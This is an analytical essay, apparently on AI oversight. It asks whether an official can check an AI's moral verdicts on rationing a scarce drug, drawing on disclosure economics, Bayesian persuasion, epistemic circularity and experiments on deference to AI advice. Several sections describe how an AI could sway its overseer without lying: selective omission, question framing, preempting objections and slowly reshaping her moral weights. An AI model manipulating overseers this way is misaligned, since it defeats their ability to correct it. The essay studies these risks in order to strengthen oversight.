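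Asking for a complete list would help her, but it might not fill every gap. Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that appeared on only one side's list, using 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most to add. Across 11 models, they found 5,748 points that only the models made and 2,542 that only the philosophers made. Many of the models' extra points were about how to reason or how to frame the dilemma. The philosophers more often added effects on institutions or the public (198 points to 135) and general duties or rights (101 to 31). The danger of setting a precedent and the equal worth of older patients are points of these kinds in the drug case.

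## Can an overseer correct for what was left out?

The official doesn't have to treat the AI's three reasons as a fair sample. When a job applicant lists exam results in every subject except mathematics, an employer can guess that the mathematics result was poor. Perhaps the official can draw a similar inference from the AI's omissions, and lower their confidence in its verdict by about the right amount without learning what it left out. Economists have worked out when this should succeed, and both economists and psychologists have tested whether people do it.

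### When silence gives the answer away

Suppose the company that makes the scarce drug has tested it in patients over 75 and rated the result from 1 (works badly) to 5 (works very well). Before the test, all five ratings were equally likely. The company can show the agency its rating or say nothing, but it can't lie, and it wants the agency to think as well of the drug as possible.

If companies always kept quiet, the agency's best guess would be the average, 3. But then a company with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show its rating. Once the agency realizes this, it should take silence to mean a 1, 2 or 3 and guess 2, which gives a company with a 3 a reason to speak up, and so on:

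| Ratings that might still be hidden | Agency's guess if it hears nothing | Companies that would now rather speak |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | Those with a 4 or 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | Those with a 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | Those with a 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

Economists call this "unraveling", and Paul Milgrom gave a classic account of it in 1981. In the end, only a company with the worst rating has nothing to gain by disclosing it, so the agency learns every rating by assuming that any company that stays silent has the worst one.

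For this to work, the agency has to know that the company has such a rating and be able to verify it. It also has to know which way the company wants to influence the agency. Real markets often fall short. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) points out that many restaurants didn't post their hygiene grades until they had to, and that many universities publicized only the rankings in which they did well.

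Verification is the easiest condition to meet when the speaker is an AI and the missing items are moral considerations. If the AI mentioned the danger of setting a precedent, the official could decide for herself whether it matters. She can also tell which way the AI is arguing, because it has given her its verdict.

She can be less sure that the AI had the missing consideration in mind. When asked, models can name most of the considerations that philosophers list, so she can reasonably assume that the AI could have mentioned equal worth. But it may have left equal worth out because it wanted a short answer or thinks the point is unimportant. Even a little such doubt lets a speaker hide things. If there is an even chance that the company never ran its test, the agency's best guess when it hears nothing is about 2.6. A company with a 1 or a 2 can then keep quiet and be mistaken for one that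 never ran the test.

The hardest condition to meet is that the official must know what the AI could have said. She will find its silence about the drug's effect on older patients suspicious only if she has thought of asking about it. Similarly, she won't notice that the AI didn't mention that the rule might become a precedent unless she has already considered this herself, in which case she doesn't need the AI to tell her. Unraveling therefore helps her most with questions she can already ask but can't answer, such as whether the drug has side effects in young patients.

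Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, reach a similar conclusion about decision makers in general. A decision maker who thinks strategically and knows the relevant variables and the speaker's preferences may need only one interested speaker. If the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, even several competing speakers are generally not enough. An overseer whose AI knows many more moral considerations than she does is closer to the second case.

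### What a weak argument reveals

The official can apply the same reasoning to the arguments the AI does give. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) gives the example of a juror who becomes less convinced of a defendant's guilt after hearing the prosecutor give a weak argument for it. This can be sensible, because a prosecutor presents the best case he has, so if his argument is weak, he probably has no stronger one.

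Suppose a capable AI can find a strong argument for 80 percent of true verdicts and 30 percent of false ones, and offers a weak argument only when it has no strong one. The official starts out 50 percent confident in a verdict, then hears a weak argument for it. Her confidence should fall to 22 percent, because the AI gives weak arguments for 20 percent of true verdicts and 70 percent of false ones. If she had come across the same argument by chance, it might have raised her confidence slightly.

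People sometimes react this way even when no advocate is involved. Brown University (2011) describes research by Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman in which people given weak evidence for a prediction sometimes rated it as less likely than people given no evidence did. One question mentioned a $250 tax credit for buying a hybrid or electric car. Even a small tax credit is a reason to expect more electric cars, so the drop in confidence here looks like a mistake.

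The official should therefore count a weak argument as evidence against the AI's verdict only if the AI was trying to make the best case it could. A chatbot that quickly writes two sentences may not have been trying to. She will also seldom see a weak argument from a capable AI, since it can usually find one that sounds strong.

### A judge who knows that someone is steering her

Assuming the worst about whatever a speaker leaves out doesn't help an overseer if the speaker hides nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show in *Bayesian Persuasion* that such a speaker can still sway the listener by choosing what to investigate.

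In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both mistakes equally bad, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report all the results.

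With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. With a perfect investigation, she would convict the guilty 30 percent. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, this gives:

| | Investigation points to guilt | Investigation points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| **Guilty (30)** | 30 | 0 |
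| **Innocent (70)** | 30 | 40 |

When the result points to guilt, the defendant is guilty half the time, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She makes no mistake in her reasoning. The laws of probability require only that her estimates of the chance of guilt average 30 percent, and they do, because she puts it at 50 percent in 60 cases and at zero in the other 40.

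The investigation also doesn't help her by her own standard. She reaches the right verdict on 70 defendants (30 guilty and 40 innocent), as many as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at the evidence.

An AI could do something similar by framing the question. Suppose the agency is considering 100 rationing rules, 30 of them fair, and the official approves a rule if it is at least as likely to be fair as unfair. The AI suggests that she ask whether each rule treats people equally over their whole lives. All 30 fair rules pass this test, but so do 30 unfair ones, including some that neglect people who are already old. She would therefore approve all 60, even though the AI told her nothing false and concealed no results, and she answered its question correctly every time.

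The judge is better placed than the official because she knows exactly how often the investigation points to an innocent person. The official would have to estimate how many unfair rules pass the AI's test, and if she guessed fewer than 30, she would be too confident in the rules she approved.

A stricter standard would limit the damage. If the judge convicted only when she was at least 90 percent sure, the prosecutor could get about 33 convictions, and only about 3 of those defendants would be innocent. It would also help if the official reported her confidence in each rule instead of just approving or rejecting it. The prosecutor gains because the judge has to turn 50 percent confidence into a conviction. If the official told the director that she was 50 percent confident in each of 60 rules, he would at least see how little the AI's test had established.

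An AI that mostly shares the official's values won't necessarily ask more revealing questions than one that shares fewer of them. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that a speaker may communicate less when the speaker's and listener's preferences become more similar.

### Working out why the AI said this

The judge and the agency in these examples can work out what every possible report or silence would mean. The coin example is easy in the same way, because there are only a few rules the speaker might be following. But if 30 considerations bear on the drug, an AI can choose three of them in 4,060 ways. To correct exactly for its choice, the official would need to know what all 30 were and how likely a sound AI and a biased one would each have been to pick these three.

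Demski argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that correcting for what a speaker left out can be impossible, not just slow. His argument concerns "logical uncertainty", which is uncertainty about what follows from things you already know. For example, you may know all the rules of arithmetic and still not know whether a large number is prime. To learn the right amount from a statement, you have to consider why the speaker made it. In the worst case, that means working out everything the speaker would go on to say, which no reasoner with limited computing power can always do. The difficulty remains even if one of the hypotheses you are considering describes the speaker perfectly.

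This result concerns the worst case, and rough corrections can still be useful. The official can suspect that an answer with three reasons on one side and none on the other is incomplete. But she can't calculate exactly how much less confident to be, and her estimate will be less reliable the more things the AI knows that she doesn't.

A reply to Demski, *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, gives a more practical case in which two political camps each have some reliable and some unreliable news sources, and you don't know which are which. If either camp persuades you, you will believe most of its sources and disbelieve most of the other camp's. Similarly, if the AI's argument about the drug persuades the official, she will probably think better of the AI, and so worry less about what it left out.

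### Do people allow for what they haven't seen?

Even a rough correction would help if people made one. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) tested whether people do, under conditions that should have made correcting easy. In their first experiment, 137 students read short legal cases. Some read both sides' arguments, and others read only one side's or just the background. They then predicted how many of 20 jurors, who had read both sides, voted for the plaintiff.

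The researchers repeatedly told students who had read only one side that the jurors had seen more than they had. The missing arguments contained no new facts and were easy to predict from the background. Students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments still predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, while those who had read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. Both groups were also more confident than students who had read both sides, giving slightly narrower ranges for their predictions, but they were generally no more accurate.

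The gap was larger when 203 other students watched actors playing lawyers deliver the arguments on video. They predicted 12.6 votes after hearing the plaintiff's lawyer and 7.7 after hearing the defendant's. In the first experiment, the bias was worst when both sides had strong and about equally persuasive arguments. The question of age and rationing seems to be such a case, which would make the official especially prone to the bias.

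In their last experiment, Brenner and colleagues asked half of 149 students, before they predicted the vote, whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. This question reduced the gap in predicted votes between students who had read the plaintiff's arguments and those who had read the defendant's from 7.1 to 2.7. On average, the students expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker. So most of the bias seems to have come from not thinking about the other side, rather than from thinking it had a poor case.

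Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, found much the same in a numerical task with a correct answer. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed. If there were fewer than three, it added numbers from the other side to reach three. The participants knew these rules and had to answer questions about them correctly before starting.

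In one task, most participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. Two numbers were missing, and both had to be below 100, so a careful participant would count each as 70 and estimate 110. Someone who ignored them would estimate 130. The 38 people in a control group, who saw a 70 on screen in place of each missing number, estimated about 110 on average. The 74 people who had to remember the missing numbers for themselves estimated about 119 on average.

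That average combines two groups. Among participants who used a consistent method, 87 percent either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely. Most people could do the necessary arithmetic, since almost 80 percent gave the right answer when Enke asked them directly what numbers above or below 100 would average. A hint to pay attention to the numbers they couldn't see cut the error roughly in half.

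Enke also made the visible numbers harder to average, while the missing ones, which were always 70, were no harder to work out. People who saw figures like 150, 104, 148 and 114 forgot the missing numbers more often than people who saw 130 four times did. He thinks the extra arithmetic distracted them. If moral arguments have the same effect, a long, intricate argument from the AI could make the official less likely to ask what is missing, even as she works harder to evaluate it.

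Unlike the two studies above, Jin and colleagues let the speaker choose what to reveal, in an experiment that closely matches the drug company example. It had 324 participants. In each of 45 rounds, a "sender" saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or said nothing. A "receiver" then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate.

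Senders reported more than 90 percent of the 4s and 5s, but only about 11 percent of the 1s and between 42 and 50 percent of the 2s. When participants got no feedback between rounds, the hidden numbers averaged about 1.7 or 1.8, while receivers guessed about 2.2 or 2.3. Many receivers were too trusting, and senders, on average, accurately predicted receivers' guesses. Participants still guessed too high after taking turns in both roles. When asked afterward, they overestimated how often senders had hidden 2s and 3s, which would make silence seem like better news than it was.

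Receivers would also have erred if they had assumed the worst about silence, as the theory of unraveling implies they should. A guess of 1 every time would have been too low by about 0.7 or 0.8 on average, because some senders with a 2 or a 3 said nothing. The receivers' actual guesses were too high, but by less on average. An official who rejected every verdict that came with an incomplete list of reasons would make a mistake similar to always guessing 1.

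Learning the secret number after every round did help. In the last 15 rounds, receivers with this feedback guessed 1.50 on average when the sender said nothing, and the true average was 1.46. Telling people how often senders had reported each number overall did not have this effect. Feedback doesn't always work, though. Enke's participants did no better after six practice tasks in which they learned the right answer.

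These experiments used students, simple numbers and short legal cases. An official with years of experience in rationing might do better, but she won't get the kind of feedback that helped the receivers. Nobody can show her, after each verdict, which considerations the AI left out and how much they should have counted.

### Checking that every statement is true

The agency might at least have someone check the AI's facts. That would catch an invented survival figure but not a misleading selection of true ones. Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025), in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, compared the two in a randomized experiment. They had language models write news articles that put a subject in a positive or negative light, using selected true statements from mainstream news reports, exaggerations, or fabrications. The fabrications had a large effect on readers'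 feelings and opinions, but no larger than the selected facts did.

Telling the truth may even make a message more persuasive. *Truth Wins* reports four experiments, with people and language models and a combined sample of 4,607, in which messages written to be true were more persuasive than messages written to be false. That is reassuring about lying, but an AI trying to persuade the official to put the young first would have little reason to lie to her. The extra years that young patients would gain are real, and a fact-checker could find nothing to correct in the AI's answer.

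## What if the AI has also shaped what the overseer finds plausible?

Suppose the AI does give the official all six considerations, three for putting the young first and three against. She no longer has to guess what it left out, but she still has to decide how much each one counts. By the weights she would have given them after careful thought, the considerations against the rule outweigh those for it by 9 to 8. If months of talking with the AI have since lowered the weight she gives to equal worth, one of the considerations against, from 5 to 3, the same list favors the rule by 8 to 7. She now approves a verdict she would once have rejected, even though she has seen every consideration and the AI has told her nothing false.

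Perhaps 5 was too high, and the AI has improved her judgment. To find out, she would have to assess the AI's influence on her judgment using that same judgment.

### Checking a fuel gauge by reading it

Philosophers have studied the closely related problem of whether anyone can use a source of belief to check that same source. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) imagines that you see a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and a friend goes and looks to check whether you are right. If she did this for a large sample of your beliefs and found 97 percent true, she would seem to have good evidence that sense perception is reliable. But she would have used sense perception to check every one. A camera wouldn't help, because somebody would have to look at the photographs.

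Alston calls this "epistemic circularity," which means supporting a source's reliability with premises that depend on that source. It differs from ordinary circular reasoning because the conclusion, that perception is reliable, isn't one of the premises. The friend only takes it for granted in practice when she trusts her eyes.

Alston thinks such an argument can still justify its conclusion. If seeing a goldfinch is enough to justify believing that one is there, the friend's premises are justified, and she can reason from them without first establishing that her eyes are reliable. But the argument can't rationally convince someone who seriously doubts her eyes, since that person would doubt the premises too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes Alston's later concession that one could say the same of gazing into a crystal ball: if it is reliable, its record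 will show that it is.

Jonathan Vogel's example of a driver named Roxanne illustrates the problem. Her fuel gauge works, but she has never checked it. Each time it reads "F", she concludes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she infers from its perfect record that the gauge is reliable. Vogel calls this "bootstrapping". He meant it as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, because every step seems justified under reliabilism. Stewart Cohen argued that the problem affects any theory on which a source can give you knowledge before you know that it is reliable. *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* describes his version, in which someone looks at a series of colored cards, notes each time that the card looks red and is red, and concludes that her color vision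 is good.

Titelbaum's diagnosis in *Tell Me You Love Me* is that Roxanne knows before she starts that she will conclude the gauge matches the tank, whatever it reads. He calls this a "no-lose investigation" and argues that if an investigation can't count against a claim, it can't support the claim either. In his example, a king wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man, so he orders the jester to tell the court about his conquests, and to invent convincing ones if he has had none. The king learns nothing from the stories he hears, even though they all happen to be true.

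### Grading with standards learned from the AI

Roxanne could have checked the tank with a dipstick. The official's own sense of fairness seems to work like a dipstick, because she uses it to judge the AI's verdicts instead of asking the AI whether they are fair. But suppose Roxanne had made her dipstick by marking on it whatever level the gauge showed each day. The two would agree every time, even if the gauge always showed a quarter of a tank too much. Similarly, if the official learned her standards from the AI, she could find its verdicts fair even when they weren't.

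Most overseers would have learned only some of their standards from the AI. Suppose that each moral question has two possible answers, and that a sound AI answers 90 percent of the questions correctly and a poor one answers half correctly. Suppose also that an overseer judging by herself is right on 70 percent, with errors independent of the AI's. But on some share of the questions, she now applies standards she learned from the AI and reaches the same answer it did.

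| Questions on which she applies the AI's standards | How often she agrees with a sound AI | How often she agrees with a poor AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 50% |
| 80% | 93% | 90% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

As the overseer learns more from the AI, she agrees with it more often, and her agreement becomes weaker evidence that the AI is sound. Suppose the agency's director thinks the AI is equally likely to be sound or poor, and then hears that she has approved ten consecutive verdicts. In the first row, he should become 94 percent confident that the AI is sound. In the second, he should be only 59 percent confident. In the third, where she has become what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector, he should stay at 50 percent. An agency that treated a high approval rate as reassuring would therefore be most reassured when the overseer's approval provided the least evidence.

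Roxanne's homemade dipstick would still show her if the gauge later broke. Similarly, the official can notice when the AI departs from the standards it taught her, for instance by ranking a 40-year-old ahead of a 70-year-old in one hospital and behind her in another, with no relevant difference between the cases. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* defends this kind of check. It is dogmatic to believe that a witness is reliable because he says so, but someone who critically examines a rich body of his testimony can learn from it how far to trust him. Lawyers do this when they catch a witness contradicting himself. But an AI that undervalued old people in every answer would not contradict itself, so this check would not reveal the bias to the official.

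### When circularity is harmless

Some circularity seems unavoidable. Bergmann, in *Externalist Responses to Skepticism*, argues that if we had to know a source was reliable before we could learn from it, we could never learn anything. Not even God, he says, could know that his ways of knowing were reliable without relying on them. He therefore considers circularity harmless unless a person seriously questions or doubts the source beforehand, or should. Serious doubt means withholding judgment about whether the source is reliable or believing that it isn't, and merely imagining that it might be wrong doesn't count.

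In *Against epistemic circularity*, Bondy (2011) repeats Bergmann's example of the damaging kind of epistemic circularity. A juror doubts that a witness named Hank is trustworthy. Another juror says she overheard Hank claim to be trustworthy, and the first replies that this settles the question.

The official may feel no such doubt about the AI, particularly if she has come to share its outlook. But on Bergmann's view, it is enough that she should doubt it. The agency asked her to check the AI because nobody had established that its moral judgment was good enough to rely on, and Anthropic itself says that training can leave a model with flawed values. An auditor can check a company's accounts without suspecting the company of anything, but whatever she privately believes about the company, she wouldn't sign the audit on its word alone.

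Bondy thinks Bergmann's distinction makes no difference, because a circular argument for a reliable source looks exactly like one for an unreliable source. He compares relying on such an argument to smelling milk when you have a cold. The milk would smell fine whether or not it had gone sour, so the smell is no reason to drink it, even if you had no doubts about the milk. On either view, an overseer can't vouch for an AI using standards she took from it.

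*What's the matter with epistemic circularity?* (2014) argues, with some qualifications, that there is nothing especially bad about using a questionable source to evaluate its own reliability. The mistake may be to trust a questionable source about anything. If so, as long as the AI's moral judgment is in question, the official shouldn't rely on what it taught her about fairness to evaluate the AI or to decide who gets the drug.

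### How much she could set aside

One might tell the official to set aside whatever she learned from the AI and judge it by the rest of what she believes. The debate over how to respond to disagreement includes a demand close to this one. Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* contrasts "steadfast" views, which let you keep your confidence, with "conciliatory" ones, which would make you revise many of your opinions on controversial matters. Conciliatory views rest partly on the idea that you must judge the other person's credentials independently of your own reasoning on the disputed question. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. The first can't argue that her friend must have miscalculated because the share is $43. She could fairly point out that her friend has had more wine, because that reason doesn't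 depend on her own calculation.

By the same principle, if the AI led the official to believe that the young should come first, she can't argue that it is a good judge of fairness because it puts them first, so she needs other grounds for trusting its judgment.

How much she has left to check the AI with depends on how much she puts aside. If she ignores only the AI's verdict and its reasons, she keeps her other views about age. If she ignores all her views about age, she still believes that suffering matters whoever is suffering and that doctors shouldn't take bribes, and she can test the AI on questions like those. But if she put aside every moral belief, she couldn't object to giving the drug to the highest bidder. She also couldn't suspect the AI of undervaluing old people, which requires some idea of how much they should count. Philosophers have found it difficult to state the demand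 for independence so that it excludes enough without excluding everything. Christensen argues that the demand, properly understood, doesn't have the bad consequences critics feared.

The sensible policy is presumably to set aside only the beliefs that the AI might have distorted, but experiments suggest that the official might not know which ones those are. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favor one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and how they answered a survey afterward.

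In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two more experiments, with 2,582 participants in all. People's attitudes again moved toward the position of a biased assistant. Most participants noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them, and warning them about it before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift. Suggestions that appeared as people typed also influenced them more than similar suggestions they only read. Both teams measured attitudes just after the writing task, so these results don't show how long the changes last. But an official who drafts memos with an AI every working day could easily come to remember its phrases as her own thoughts.

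Expertise may not protect the overseer from this influence. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave professional philosophers, other academics and nonacademics moral scenarios in different orders. The order influenced the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterward, such as the doctrine that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect. An overseer would use principles like these to judge an AI. In a 2015 follow-up, the effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issues in question, or among participants who had to wait and were encouraged to consider other versions of the case. An AI that leads a conversation about rationing might influence the overseer in the same way by choosing which patient to discuss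 first, without saying anything false.

### An answer that feels clear

C. Thi Nguyen describes another way to influence people's thinking in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021). Nobody has time to investigate everything, so we need some signal that we have thought about a question enough, and we often rely on a feeling of clarity. Someone who can give us this feeling without the understanding can get us to stop thinking too early, much as a food company can exploit our taste for sugar. Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories, which seem to explain everything at once, and bureaucratic measures that reduce a complicated matter to a number.

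Years of life is such a number. Once the official starts thinking about rationing this way, she can rank any two patients in seconds and explain the ranking to anyone. Equal worth gives her no figure to compare, and she still has to work out the awkward question of what treating people as equals requires when there isn't enough for everyone. Years of life will probably feel clearer to her, which makes it easier to use but isn't evidence that it matters more than equal worth. An AI that always explained cases in terms of years of life could teach her to find other ways of thinking vague, and she would then see no need to ask whether she was missing something.

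### Objections she has already heard about

A speaker can also weaken or even neutralize an objection before other people raise it. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this "evidential preemption". *Against Evidential Preemption* (Butzer 2024) quotes his formula for it: "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p". This has little to do with preemption by an authority, in which the authority's word replaces your own reasons.

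For example, the AI might tell the official that doctors who treat old people will argue that all patients have equal worth, but that the young should still come first. A week later, one of these doctors makes that argument. The official expected it and assumes the AI has already taken it into account, so she barely considers it.

Begby thinks her reaction can be rational. He would argue that if she is entitled to trust the AI's conclusion, she is also entitled to trust its assessment of all the evidence, including the objection. And evidence she fully expected shouldn't change her mind much.

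Butzer replies that the AI's warning was new evidence. If a stranger told you that it was 2 PM but that other people might say it was 4 PM, you should immediately become less sure that it was 2 PM. Likewise, if learning that experienced doctors disagree should lower the official's confidence in the rule from 80 percent to 65, she should lower it on the day the AI mentions them. The warning only changes when she should take the disagreement into account. Butzer allows that she could reasonably discount the doctors if she already had good evidence that the AI was a better judge than they are. But an overseer doesn't have that evidence yet, so by discounting the doctors she would be assuming what she was supposed to check.

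That seems right about what she should do, but Butzer doesn't deny that the tactic works on people. The tactic also puts an honest AI in an awkward position. If the AI leaves the objection out, it misleads her. If it mentions the objection briefly and dismisses it, she may be less willing to listen to someone who believes it.

### Drifting without a landmark

In most fields, people with bad judgment eventually find out that their judgment is bad. *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, also by Nguyen, explains how this can fail to happen. Anyone can see whether a mechanic got the car started, even without knowing anything about engines. Most people can't judge particle physics directly, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors work. A "cognitive island" is a field with neither kind of test, so only people who are already good at it can recognize others who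 are. Nguyen doesn't try to prove that morality is an island, but he considers it one of the most likely candidates.

Some philosophers conclude that moral advice is useless because anyone who needs it can't tell who is good at giving it. Nguyen disagrees, since most people are neither moral experts nor complete novices. If you generally trust a friend's moral sense, you might take his word that a costume is offensive even if you can't see that it is. Or if a friend can explain strong intuitions that you have but can't put into words, you have some reason to think she understands them more deeply than you do.

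These are reasonable ways to choose a guide, but they all depend on your own judgment. If your judgment is badly wrong, you will choose guides who make it worse, and their agreement will reassure you. Nguyen calls this a "runaway echo chamber". It can develop when you use other people to check your beliefs, rely on your own judgment to choose them, and have no test independent of your own ability. This can happen even if nobody is lazy, dishonest or closed-minded.

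An AI can probably explain an official's moral intuitions better than most of her friends can, and she may come to trust it for that reason. Suppose the AI gives equal worth a weight of only 1, and each long conversation closes a tenth of the gap between her weight and the AI's. Her weight starts at 5 and falls to 4.6, then 4.24, then 3.92. No single step would alarm her, but after the third, the complete list of considerations narrowly favors putting the young first. After twenty conversations, her weight is about 1.5. If she also graded the AI after each conversation, by whatever standards she held at the time, she would disagree with it less and less, and might well report that it was improving.

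Nguyen points out that we rely on people around us to tell us when we have behaved badly, and that we can reasonably take some comfort from their silence. But if everyone in the overseer's office has been talking to the same AI, she should take much less comfort from her colleagues' silence.

### Parents, teachers and books

This argument may seem to prove too much. If being influenced by others disqualified a person's judgment, nobody could judge anything, because nobody works out moral standards from nothing. The official perhaps got her belief that people are of equal worth from her parents, her school or a novel, and nobody says she is reasoning in a circle when she uses it.

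This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that influence from an AI is corrupting in itself. Nguyen says that someone who starts with some sound judgment can use good guides to improve it. Peter, from the earlier example, has trouble recognizing sexism. An AI might discuss examples with him until he could recognize it for himself. This would shape his standards and make him a better judge of his employer, his friends and his own behavior.

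But his agreeing with the AI now would give him little reason to conclude that it was a good judge of sexism. Whether his reasoning is circular depends on what he is trying to find out. Similarly, a woman who learned what fairness is from her father can use what he taught her to decide whether a tax is fair. But if she wants to know whether his idea of fairness was right, it hardly helps that the idea seems right to her.

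Children do find fault with their parents, often by their parents' own standards. A daughter whose father taught her never to lie may be the first to object when he lies about a debt. An official could likewise catch an AI whose conduct fell short of what it had taught her. Discovering that the lesson itself was wrong is harder. If the father had taught his daughter that lying to foreigners isn't wrong, she would probably have to learn otherwise from a teacher, a friend or a foreigner.

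Most people have many such teachers, who disagree with one another and make different mistakes. When someone has only one, we readily call her reasoning circular. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes people who consider a guru reliable because what he says is true, but believe it is true because he said it. Begby discusses cults and childhood indoctrination as cases where the believers' intellectual character may not be at fault. So it matters that the official is judging the source that taught her, and how much she has learned from anyone else, but not that the source is a machine.

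She is also in a better position than Alston's friend at the kitchen window. Alston at one time defended our reliance on perception partly for practical reasons, because we could hardly give it up and would have no better way to defend whatever replaced it. No official depends on an AI for her moral views as much as we depend on perception. Suppose she learned about fairness from her grandmother, from ten years of hospital work and from the AI. As long as she still remembers what she learned from the first two, she can compare it with what the AI taught her.

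## Do people evaluate an AI's moral arguments, and does evaluation track truth?

An official who reads the AI's three reasons for treating the young first may weigh them carefully, or she may see nothing obviously wrong and approve the verdict. The agency's director would get the same signed memo either way. Psychologists have recently studied which of these people do. Others have measured how often people agree with an AI when it argues for true claims and when it argues for false ones.

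### Good reasons, bad reasons and none

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three online studies in the UK that used everyday moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, you have agreed to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200 and then discover you could get $300 online. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote four sentences of advice for each side. It wrote that keeping the promise would show integrity and strengthen the relationship. Its case for selling online was that the extra $100 could pay for new technology or education and that the uncle would probably understand.

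In the first study, 189 people read advice on six such dilemmas and marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from the self-interested option to the altruistic one. The researchers told some of them that ChatGPT had written the advice, and others that it came from Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy. People who read the self-interested advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more self-interested than people who read the altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, but advice attributed to him was no more persuasive.

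The second study tested whether a record of bad advice would make people more cautious. Its 490 participants answered a dilemma themselves and then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI about problems of their own choosing. For about half of them, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to give useless advice. For example, it recommended daily interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share of a group project. Participants rated the useless advice -33 on average on a scale from -50 to 50, compared with 38 for the useful advice. AdviceAI then advised them on the original dilemma, and they answered it again. Its self-interested advice moved their answers about 18 points on average, whether its earlier advice had been useful or useless.

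People seem to have responded to the advice itself, whatever they thought of the adviser. They might have found the reasons convincing or simply followed the recommendation. To find out which, the researchers gave 663 people one of three versions of a self-interested recommendation. One group read the original advice with its reasons. Another read only the recommendation, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to keep the length similar. The third read absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200.

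The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points toward the self-interested option, and good reasons made no statistically significant difference. The absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way, which the researchers had not predicted.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to an AI's moral advice when it "seems good enough". They look for obvious faults, and if they find none, the recommendation itself persuades them. This gives an official overseeing the AI some protection, since she wouldn't accept a rationing rule that it defended by claiming laptops are sentient. But it wouldn't protect her from an AI that undervalued old people, because the AI could cite respectable reasons, such as years of life and a fair share of life.

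Asking people what persuaded them would not have revealed this. Participants who read good reasons were more likely than those who read none to report that the reasons had made them rethink their answer, but their answers had not moved significantly further. An official who sincerely says an argument changed her mind might have changed it without the argument.

According to Landes and colleagues, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found much the same in *Justification optional* (2026). Their participants considered a single dilemma about whether to sacrifice some people for others. They saw what looked like a screenshot of ChatGPT 3.5 giving a recommendation, with or without a short justification. Including the justification didn't make the advice more persuasive.

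### Why reasons might matter more than this suggests

The averages in the third study imply that the advice with good reasons moved people about 10 points, compared with 7 for the bare recommendation. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but it may still be real. The researchers had planned for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 9 points in people's final answers, so they could easily have missed one of 3.

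The version without reasons also repeated both prices, and most people can work out for themselves why they might want an extra $100. Someone who reads the recommendation may look at the dilemma again and find the reasons on her own. The AI's advice would then have worked as inspiration rather than authority, in the terms of Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, because she would have evaluated the question herself. This study can't distinguish her from someone who deferred to the AI. An experiment would be more informative if it gave reasons that people couldn't have thought of themselves, such as survival figures for a new drug.

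The advice was also very short, the model is now more than two years old, and the participants had nothing at stake. An official with a professional duty and an afternoon to think might do better. But rationing a scarce drug is a bioethical dilemma with complex details and uncertain outcomes, and Landes and colleagues think people may be particularly likely to defer on such dilemmas.

### How often people accept true and false answers

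Even careful evaluation helps the director only if it makes the official more likely to accept the AI's true conclusions than its false ones. Goldman's ratio compares these two likelihoods, and researchers can estimate it using questions with known answers.

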